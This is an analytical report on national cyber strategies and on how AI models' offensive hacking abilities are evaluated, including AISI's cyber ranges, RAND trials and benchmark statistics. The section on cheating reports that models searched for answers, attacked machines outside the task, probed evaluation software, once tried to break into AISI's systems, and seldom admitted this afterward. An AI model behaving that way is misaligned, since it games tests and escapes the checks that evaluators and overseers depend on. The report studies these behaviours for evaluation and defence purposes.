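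British ministers have relied heavily on voluntary measures. They have asked businesses to sign a Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to discuss cybersecurity at board level and better manage risks from suppliers. The government calls the pledge a central pillar of the coming National Cyber Action Plan. A code of practice for secure software is also voluntary, and companies such as Cisco and Santander promote it as "ambassadors". Ministers may introduce more legal requirements later. They plan to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which Martin thinks could matter more to technology companies than the sums in the October budget. They also plan to legislate on ransomware, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the duties on critical infrastructure.

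Singapore combines the two methods according to how quickly each can work. In April 2026 CSA advised companies to prepare for frontier models, and in May its commissioner sent an open letter on the subject to all owners of critical infrastructure. CSA says it also requires these owners to obtain a security certificate, the Cyber Trust mark, by the end of 2027. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act already regulated the most important systems, but the certificate also covers the ordinary office networks around them, which an intruder might use to reach them.

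Cyprus requires an early warning within 6 hours of a cyber incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The Digital Cooperation Organisation cautions that such a duty has limited value if the team receiving the report lacks the capacity to respond. Law seems best suited to basic protections that change slowly and that many organisations would otherwise postpone. Advice is better for details that may change with the next AI model.

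### Protecting government first or the whole economy

A government can order its own departments to improve their cybersecurity without waiting for legislation, and it holds tax, benefit and health data that citizens cannot refuse to provide. The UK's Government Cyber Action Plan, published on 6 January 2026, starts with those departments. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services*, ministers link the plan to their wider aim of moving public services online, which they think could save up to £45 billion through higher productivity, but only if people trust the services.

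In 2022 the government set a target for all its organisations to withstand known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030. It admits at the start of the new plan, which replaces the earlier approach, that it will miss this target, according to techUK's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security*. The miss is more serious because the target did not cover undiscovered flaws, which AI models are now finding.

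A new Government Cyber Unit is to coordinate the work across departments. By April 2027 it should have its powers, departments should know who is responsible for which risks, and a new government cyber profession should be recruiting and training staff. By April 2029 the unit is to have extended this system across government. The last phase is continuous improvement, with more central services and closer attention to suppliers. techUK also dates this phase to April 2029, probably meaning its start. The plan's four objectives, none of them specific to AI, are to see risks more clearly, deal with the most severe ones, respond faster and raise resilience across government.

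The plan has £210 million in funding. Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio called this "nowhere near enough to address the scale of the problem" in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Launches New Cyber Unit to Bolster Defences Against Cyber Threats*. Illumio sells security products, so he has an interest in larger budgets, but £210 million is only about a ninth of what the attack on Jaguar Land Rover is estimated to have cost the economy.

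That attack is also the best argument for a strategy that covers more than government. Private companies own most of the cloud and telecoms systems that public services depend on, and a carmaker's shutdown can harm thousands of suppliers. The National Cyber Action Plan is meant to cover this wider economy, but ministers have repeatedly delayed it. Officials first planned it as a national cyber strategy, then renamed it. They were close to publishing it in July 2026 when Prime Minister Keir Starmer resigned, and they later missed a date in mid-November. In late November the plan was still unpublished, with a launch expected on 9 December. That month the House of Lords National Resilience Committee wrote that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks.

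According to Martin, the plan will have three pillars, called Threat, Growth and Resilience. Its AI provisions are not public, but the October budget shows where some of the money will go:

- £120 million over four years for AISI
- £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will use AI to search for vulnerabilities
- £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive AI agents
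- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will deal with threats from AI agents that act autonomously

These sums total £290 million, more than the entire public-sector plan. The UK has therefore begun paying for a strategy it has not yet published. The funding has let some work go ahead despite the delay, but businesses still don't know what the government will expect of them or when.

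The United States is also trying to reach the private economy on a smaller scale, through state pilot programmes. According to MeriTalk's *Cairncross Highlights Next Steps for National Cyber Strategy*, Cairncross announced pilots for water in Texas, beef in South Dakota and rural hospitals. Federal and state officials would test defensive technology, some of it AI, with the operators, then extend whatever worked. Pilots can prevent expensive mistakes, and small water companies and hospitals have little money to run their own experiments. But a tool that works in a pilot with federal experts on hand may do much less for a utility that has no security staff.

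A government with little money has good reason to protect its own systems first, since it can start immediately. But it shouldn't wait until that work is finished to start protecting the rest of the economy, because the work can take years and attackers can choose private targets in the meantime. The UK set its target for government systems in 2022 and will still not have met it eight years later.

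### Turning a strategy into work

The American strategy is unusually short. It is about one-seventh as long as the Biden administration's 2023 strategy, according to Matthew Ferren, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

National strategies follow no single standard, as RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* notes, and some governments include budget lines and specific tasks while others keep to broad aims. A short strategy is easier to read and leaves agencies room to adapt as AI changes. But the American strategy doesn't specify which agency must do what, by when or with what money. The White House (2026) said when announcing it that the pillars would guide action and spending through "follow-on policy vehicles", so much depends on those later policies.

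On the day of the release, 6 March, President Trump also signed an executive order against cybercrime and fraud. Such orders matter because they give agencies specific tasks, while White House strategies "lack enforcing power", according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026). Cairncross had said that an action plan would accompany the strategy, but none did. In mid-April congressional staff were still waiting for implementation guidance, and Cairncross said to expect more executive orders, according to CyberScoop's *Executive orders likely ahead in next steps for national cyber strategy* (2026). In June the White House's web page *Office of The National Cyber Director* listed the strategy but no implementation plan, although the government may have given agencies unpublished instructions. An executive order on AI security followed that month. Officials also worked on a Cyber Academy,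 which would bring existing federal training programmes under one strategy.

Sean Cairncross, the strategy's main author, left in November after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to Geller (2026) in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, reports instead that the senior Trump aide Stephen Miller had pushed for his departure because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director. She described her aims as modernisation and resilience, but it is unclear whether this means less emphasis on deterrence. The next permanent director will need confirmation by a Senate that Democrats control from January 2027.

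A change of director is more disruptive when the published strategy leaves so much to the people who carry it out. The European plan depends less on individuals. It assigns each of its nine actions to a named body, and eight of them have deadlines, mostly by the end of 2026. Deadlines let outsiders see when the work hasn't been done, though they don't guarantee that it will be, as the UK's 2030 target shows.

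### Fixing the plan for years or revising it often

Critics of multi-year plans argue that AI now moves so fast that a plan is out of date before its first review. Recent events partly support this. The British public-sector plan dates from January 2026 and the American strategy from March. Anthropic previewed Mythos that spring. The White House then re-examined its approach to AI security and issued the June order, so its strategy needed a substantial addition within about three months.

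The British plan runs longer, so it faces a larger change in AI capabilities. AISI found that, up to 2025, the length of cyber task that models can complete doubled every eight months. At that rate, it would double about five times between the plan's publication and April 2029, making the tasks roughly 30 times as long. The European Commission, citing more recent AISI research, notes that the pace may be increasing.

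Most of what a multi-year plan contains doesn't depend on the latest AI model. It takes years to recruit staff, replace legacy systems, pass laws and train response teams, and the work is much the same whichever model an attacker uses. Costa Rica's institutions needed money and an operational plan rather than a better forecast of the attackers' tools. Annual strategies would not have kept the UK on track for its 2030 target either, because the outstanding work concerned known weaknesses.

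Faster attacks also make preparation more valuable. In financially motivated attacks that CrowdStrike observed in 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first hacked machine to a second. The fastest took 27 seconds. Officials cannot decide in that time who has the authority to disconnect a hospital's network, so they have to settle it in advance, write it down and practise it.

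This reply holds for the lasting parts of a plan but not for its timetable. In November 2026 the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026), but the British government does not expect to have fully extended its new public-sector system until April 2029. Central government and critical infrastructure overlap only partly, in health care and other services. Still, the right measures may arrive too late. Because models are improving quickly, governments should reorder the work so that the systems whose failure would do the most harm come first.

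Some governments already handle the fast-changing parts separately. Singapore's agency issued its advisory and open letter months before the new strategy was ready. In Europe, ENISA is to publish guidance on AI-powered threats continuously from the third quarter of 2026, while the underlying laws stay the same. Canada promises to update its national security strategy within four years, with more detailed plans in the meantime. It has given few costs or delivery dates, according to NetNewsLedger's *Ottawa puts economic resilience at centre of new national security plan* (2026). Four years is reasonable for aims such as a secure energy supply, but assumptions about what an AI agent can do need updating much sooner.

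Departments and companies can't plan their spending if a strategy's priorities change every few months, and a government can use a new plan to drop an old target without anyone noticing. The British government at least stated openly that it would miss the 2030 goal. A sensible strategy would keep institutions, legal duties and long-term funding stable, and review assumptions about AI at least twice a year. Critics of long plans would have a stronger case if attackers regularly broke into organisations that had done the basic security work, because a long plan would then commit money to defences that no longer helped.

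### How the strategies compare

Of the sums in the table, the UK's £210 million is for public-sector cybersecurity in general, while its budget items and the EU's €200 million are specifically for AI.

| Country or bloc | AI aims | Money | Legal force | Deadline | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Use AI tools and agents to defend federal networks and disrupt attackers; secure American AI systems and data centres | None stated in the strategy | None of its own; executive orders bind federal agencies | None in the strategy | Office of the National Cyber Director |
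| United Kingdom, public services | None among the four objectives | £210 million | Government policy for departments | April 2027 to build the new system; April 2029 to extend it | Government Cyber Unit in DSIT |
| United Kingdom, wider economy | Plan unpublished in late November 2026; the budget funds model testing, AI searches for vulnerabilities and defensive agents | £290 million in the October 2026 budget | Voluntary pledge; new laws in preparation | Launch expected 9 December 2026 | Several, including the NCSC and AISI |
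| Singapore | Evaluate and adapt models instead of building them | Directed to evaluation and adaptation | Certification compulsory for critical infrastructure operators | End of 2027 for certification | CSA |
| European Union | Test models before release; secure access to them; speed up patching; develop European tools | €200 million | The plan adds no duties; the AI Act, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act are binding | Most actions by the end of 2026; evaluation capacity in 2027 | European Commission and ENISA |

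## Measuring how well AI models can attack

A government that reviews its assumptions about AI twice a year needs measurements to check them against. Most of these come from capability evaluations, in which a model attacks systems built for the test. AISI runs these evaluations for the British government and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs them for the American one, while AI developers and security companies run their own. The public usually hears a single score, which depends heavily on choices the evaluator made before the test.

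### How an evaluator runs a test

The evaluator starts by choosing tasks with an outcome that a computer can check. In AISI's tests the outcome is whether the model recovers the hidden text, or flag. The tasks should range from easy to very hard, because a task that every model solves, or none does, can't show which model is better. AISI grades difficulty by the experience a person would need. It uses 70 tasks to compare models over time. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and 8 call for more than ten years in the field, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

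The agent then needs tools. *Cybench* (2024), an early public set of tests, gave the agent a description of each task, starter files and a command line. Better software around a model can change its score considerably. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far they got in attacks on a network. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, while Claude Mythos scored 80. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 additional attack software, and the result undermined the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

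Evaluators may also switch off a model's safeguards. AISI and CAISI did this in July 2026 to measure the full ability of leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Scores from such tests overstate what an ordinary user can do with the public version.

Next the evaluator sets the token budget, which limits how many tokens (short pieces of text) the model can use in a run. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model the institute tested could finish its main cyber range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen every model fail to finish.

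A model's output is partly random, so the same model may solve a task once and fail the next time. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and report either the average success rate of a single attempt ("pass@1") or the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts ("pass@k"). Pass@k is always at least as high as pass@1 and often much higher. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. OpenAI has reported some of its capture-the-flag results over 12 attempts and its cyber ranges over 16, while AISI's figures are averages for single attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research organisation that tracks AI progress. These percentages are not directly comparable. Pass@k is more relevant to an unmonitored system, where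 an attacker can keep trying, than to a monitored network, where each failure may raise the alarm.

In a long attack, the evaluator also scores milestones, because otherwise a run that failed at the last step would count the same as one that failed at the first.

Finally, evaluators need to read the transcripts, the full record of the agent's commands and their results. A pass rate doesn't show how the model reached the outcome, and the many pieces of software in a test can contain bugs, as AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out. A score of zero may only mean that the task was broken. Scores can also be too high. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber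 within reach of novices*). Unless the evaluator resets every system between runs, the second model gets credit for the first one's work.

### Isolated tasks, simulated networks and human trials

Capture-the-flag tasks are comparatively cheap to run and can be marked automatically, so evaluators can use many. *Cybench* took 40 from four professional-level competitions. Many were too hard for the agents of 2024, so *Cybench* divided each task into smaller steps to show partial progress. Two years later, the best models solve nearly all the tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the institute's hardest (expert-level) tasks before April 2025, but that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later.

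Each of these tasks tests a skill in isolation. A real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across several machines, remember what each step revealed and recover from dead ends. A cyber range tests whether an agent can do this. But experts have to build each range by hand, so AISI had only two in May 2026 and treats comparisons based on them as weaker evidence than those based on its larger set of short tasks. A stalled run is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be unable to sustain a long operation.

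Neither type of test shows how much AI helps a person. To measure that, researchers need a trial in which some people have AI and others don't. These trials capture what automated tests miss, such as people misunderstanding the model's answer, losing patience or failing to get past a refusal. But they take months, and newer models come out in the meantime.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to work through 32 steps, from exploring its surroundings to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* quotes an earlier AISI estimate of 14 hours. AISI's account of the Mythos test gives the higher number without mentioning a revision.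 The most likely explanation is small changes to the expected time for several of the steps, which could easily add six hours. The difference doesn't affect how many steps a model completes, but it makes the same attack sound over 40% longer.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three of its ten runs, the first model to do so. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

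AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed one run in ten (TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

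Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The earlier version of Mythos could not complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later version completed three of ten runs, and no other model had completed any by then.

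These tests cost little to run. AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices. The same run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. A cheap run may be poor value for an attacker, since DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model than either Opus. The cost per completed attack is therefore more informative than the cost per run. Anthropic indicated that Mythos could cost five times as much as an Opus model, or roughly $425 a run. A completed attack would then cost about $1,400 if three runs in ten succeeded, or about $700 if six in ten did. These figures exclude the cost of the experts who build the range and read the transcripts.

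### What ten runs can show

Chance could easily explain the apparent doubling of ability from three finished runs to six. If a model finishes each run with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of exactly three finishes in ten is 120 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)⁷. Even if the true rate is 30%, this comes to only 27%, so most batches of ten runs would have more or fewer than three finishes.

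The same reasoning gives the range of true rates that fit an observed result, such as three finishes in ten attempts. If the true rate were 7%, about one in 40 batches of ten attempts would have three or more finishes. If it were 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare. Statisticians call the range from 7% to 65% a 95% confidence interval. The intervals below are calculated from the published counts for The Last Ones.

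| Model | Runs finished | True finishing rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | under 1% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos overlap from 26% to 65%. If both were equally capable and finished nine of their twenty runs between them, a gap of three or more runs would appear by chance 37% of the time. On Cooling Tower, the later version finished three runs and the earlier one none, which is some evidence that the later version is better, but this gap could also be luck. The zero for Opus 4.6 doesn't prove that it can't finish, since a model that finishes one run in four on average would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

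An evaluator would need about 40 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At $425 a run, this would cost about $34,000, a small sum compared with the £120 million AISI received in October. When more runs aren't practical, the average number of steps helps because every run contributes to it, including the failures. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues a test while the result is uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise enough.

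Repeating a test reduces only the error due to chance. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would give a very precise success rate for that network, but a government would still have to judge how closely it resembles a real one.

### Novices with chatbots and with agents

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. It had 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without them. Participants had eight hours to attempt three multi-step attacks.

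AI helped less than many people would expect. On the easiest attack, it raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and the groups, formed by dividing 157 people by skill and access to AI, were so small that even a large difference may be due to chance. Among novices who finished, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, but this difference was also insignificant, and the comparison excludes everyone who gave up or ran out of time. AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack, and it seems to have done so by giving them basic skills, or perhaps the confidence to continue.

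Safeguards also led to refusals for half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process froze. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that fairly skilled people had failed to complete a few months before.

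That conclusion is plausible, but no novices took part in the second study. RAND's researchers gave the instructions a novice might give, but they probably recognised a frozen process sooner than a novice would. The second study also used newer models and let them act by themselves instead of advising a person, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. A small trial with real novices and current agents would resolve most of this uncertainty.

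The original trial was published on 28 May 2026, and a follow-up largely superseded it on 25 June. A government that relied only on the first report could have felt reassured for those four weeks.

### An open benchmark

AISI hasn't published The Last Ones as a benchmark that others can run, so outside researchers cannot easily check its results. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an open alternative built at Fudan University in China. In the first part, an agent attacks 15 real web applications from outside, which contain 110 vulnerabilities. In the second, it starts with a foothold in one of eight simulated company networks, which have a total of 156 internal machines, and tries to spread.

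GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best of the six systems, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more specific hints, such as the location and type of the vulnerabilities, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The hints roughly doubled its success on the web tasks, so much of the difficulty there lay in working out where to attack. The agents also missed hidden parts of websites and got different results from one run to the next. In networks with some defences, they set off honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to expose intruders. They also found real flaws that the researchers hadn't included in the benchmark, some of them previously unknown.

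GPT-5.5 therefore looks very capable on AISI's range, where it sometimes takes over a whole network, and mediocre on Fudan's, where it fails most tasks. Both results can be correct, because the Fudan agents had different budgets and, on the web tasks, had to find their own way in, a step that AISI's test omits. Either result could be cited alone to alarm or reassure a minister.

Publishing a benchmark lets others repeat the test and find mistakes in it. But the answers may then end up in the training data of later models, or on a web page that an agent can find during the test.

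### Cheating, saturated tests and missing defenders

Looking up the answer is one of several ways models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that reaches the goal by an unintended shortcut. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal the flag.

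AISI used another AI model to search the records of test runs for cheating. Every model it checked had tried to cheat without being prompted to. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher because the monitoring model misses some cases. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that how a developer trains a model has a large influence.

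In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have worked against less secure systems.

These figures count attempts, most of which need not affect a published score. AISI's staff read the transcripts of its published evaluations by hand, and to their knowledge no successful cheat has inflated a result. Asking the models is not a reliable check, because when questioned they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Other evaluators have had more trouble with cheating, which significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

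A model that breaks into the scoring system instead of solving the task has still shown some hacking skill. Evaluators are right to exclude such runs when they measure a particular ability, but they should report them separately because real attackers aren't bound by the test's rules.

Some tests fail to show improvement because they are saturated, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. The maximum may be below 100%, since some tasks contain mistakes. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the vulnerabilities in one large benchmark had descriptions too vague to identify them, so it put the highest achievable score at 95%. AISI's short tasks reached their limit in spring 2026. Mythos Preview solved the six longest, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt with a small token budget. AISI uses these tasks to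 calculate time horizons, so its estimates for the newest models became very uncertain during the period when horizons were rising fastest.

New tests quickly become too easy for AI models. In June, Epoch AI named ExploitBench as a benchmark on which models still had room to improve. The benchmark uses 41 real flaws from the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100% on it.

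Evaluators can avoid a fixed maximum score by testing models on real software. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes how the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote a working attack for it. Such a discovery is evidence that a model's abilities extend beyond artificial exercises. But because nobody knows how many flaws the database contains, evaluators can't calculate a success rate to compare with the next model's.

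In these tests, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also had no active defenders and lacked the security tools that many companies use. Models were not penalized for actions that would normally raise an alarm. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker can already access. It has since tested models against a hardened network. Testing without defenders overstates how dangerous a model is, and testing with a small token budget understates it. Evaluators cannot assume that these errors cancel out, because nobody has measured either for a typical company.

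### Whether Mythos was overhyped

All these difficulties came up in the dispute over Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, described a leap in its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and restricted access to about 50 companies. Some critics called the restriction excessive or a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Bowley pointed out that Mythos was roughly on the existing trend in capture-the-flag tasks and that Opus 4.6 wasn't far behind on The Last Ones. Others noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release.

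Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate abilities. Exploiting a vulnerability means working out inputs that use the flaw to give an attacker something useful, such as control of the machine.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview appears to be better than GPT-5.5 at exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Epoch AI says the two models had seemed equal because some testers used an earlier version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were nearly saturated. Anthropic's partners received only the later version. The index is much stronger evidence of a real difference between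 the versions than ten runs on one range, but it depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI could find.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a much better model, more searching, or both. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and a large enough search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws.

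Sceptics have two further pieces of evidence. Mythos found just one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos was better than earlier tools. Separately, AISLE, a security start-up, reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Neither piece of evidence is decisive, because other AI tools had already searched curl and may have left few flaws to find, and recognising a flaw that another model has discovered can be much easier than finding it in a large program.

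Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers. The security company XBOW found that Mythos missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, The Decoder reported. But XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. Counting the vulnerabilities a model finds doesn't measure its performance for a given sum, which matters a great deal to a defender with a fixed budget.

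Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was more than hype. It judged the model clearly better at exploiting flaws, and thought its advantage in finding them came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This is a fair reading of the evidence. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is a weak counterargument, because the release doesn't show how many attackers tried to get past the model's safeguards or succeeded. A direct test would give Mythos and an older model the same budget and the same unsearched code, then count the confirmed flaws each found.

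The lead was brief. Anthropic released a somewhat stronger successor, Mythos 5, in June. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken it on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

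## Testing whether defences hold against AI attackers

The Last Ones shows that some models can take over a small, weakly defended network, but not that they could take over a hospital's network. It is a capability test, which compares models on the same network. To find out whether a hospital's defences would hold, testers need a defence test, which runs the same attacker against different defences to see which stop the attack, which only slow it and which make no difference.

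### What a defence test has to measure

The test network needs the security controls that real organisations use, and it also needs machines without vulnerabilities, because attackers waste time on them. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on attacks against single web servers with a known vulnerability, then against groups of servers, some of which had no vulnerability. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.37 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.47 to 0.16. Many agents got stuck investigating the servers that had no vulnerability.

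Testers also need to run the same attack without the defence. Liu and colleagues put three vulnerable web applications behind up-to-date firewalls that filter suspicious requests. They write that every model failed all three tasks, but their results table shows one success in three for three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even if every model had failed, the failures would be evidence for the firewalls only if the same models could break into the applications without them.

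Stormbreaker, a test system from the US Department of Energy, has this comparison built in. Its users, who are meant to include utilities and grid operators, can change one component at a time and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Knowing where the model fails is more useful to a defender than a pass or fail result, because a defence that only just stopped the current model will probably not stop the next one.

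The test also needs people defending the network, and the testers have to record when those defenders notice the attack. "An alert can arrive in seconds," Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), but the decision to take a live system offline can still take an hour. A good record therefore includes at least four times: the attacker's first action, the first alarm, the first response and the moment the attacker lost access. If the testers record only that the defenders detected the attack, a team that caught it after five minutes gets the same mark as one that caught it after the data had gone.

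These times matter more because the AI attack tools now in use are noisy. Help Net Security says they sacrifice stealth for speed, and Ireland's cyber agency expects them to run into decoys by mistake.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. Nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. The NCSC did not find a complete route to the goal in its review either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

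The network has more defences than many real companies have. It is divided into three parts, for office work, system management and research. Each has its own Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many organisations use to control who can log in to what. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, so that they don't expose their powerful accounts while reading email. The machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them and run endpoint protection, a descendant of antivirus software.

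Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network, and to prove it by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password. The models received no guidance beyond this objective.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost per success | True success rates that fit |
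|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | 74% to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI cautioned that GPT-5.6 Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

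Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI's chief executive told The Guardian that AISI had expected the range to hold for much longer. AISI's technical report says both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Those ranges contained planted weaknesses, so they could show only whether a model found what the builders already knew about, whereas Zero Energy could show whether a model finds mistakes the builders had missed. This is closer to the position of a company that believes its network is secure. But a range without a planned route has no natural list of steps to score, so it is harder to say how close GPT-5.6 Sol came.

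The last column of the table is calculated from the counts, in the same way as the intervals for The Last Ones. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, it wins all twelve with probability *p*¹². This probability is 2.5%, the usual limit for a 95% confidence interval, when *p* is about 0.74. A model that fails about one time in four would therefore still win all twelve runs in about one batch out of 40. By the same calculation, twelve failures in a row would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%.

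An attacker with a 74% chance of success per attempt has a 93% chance of getting in within two attempts, at a cost of roughly $340. The difference between a 74% and a 100% success rate therefore hardly matters on an unmonitored network, but it could decide the outcome on a monitored one.

### How far the Zero Energy result carries over

The interval accounts only for chance, not for a fault in Zero Energy's set-up that affected every run. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems directly, when AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing machines first. AISI's reviewers had not noticed the error. The models still had no passwords, but according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI acknowledges that they began from a position of "assumed compromise".

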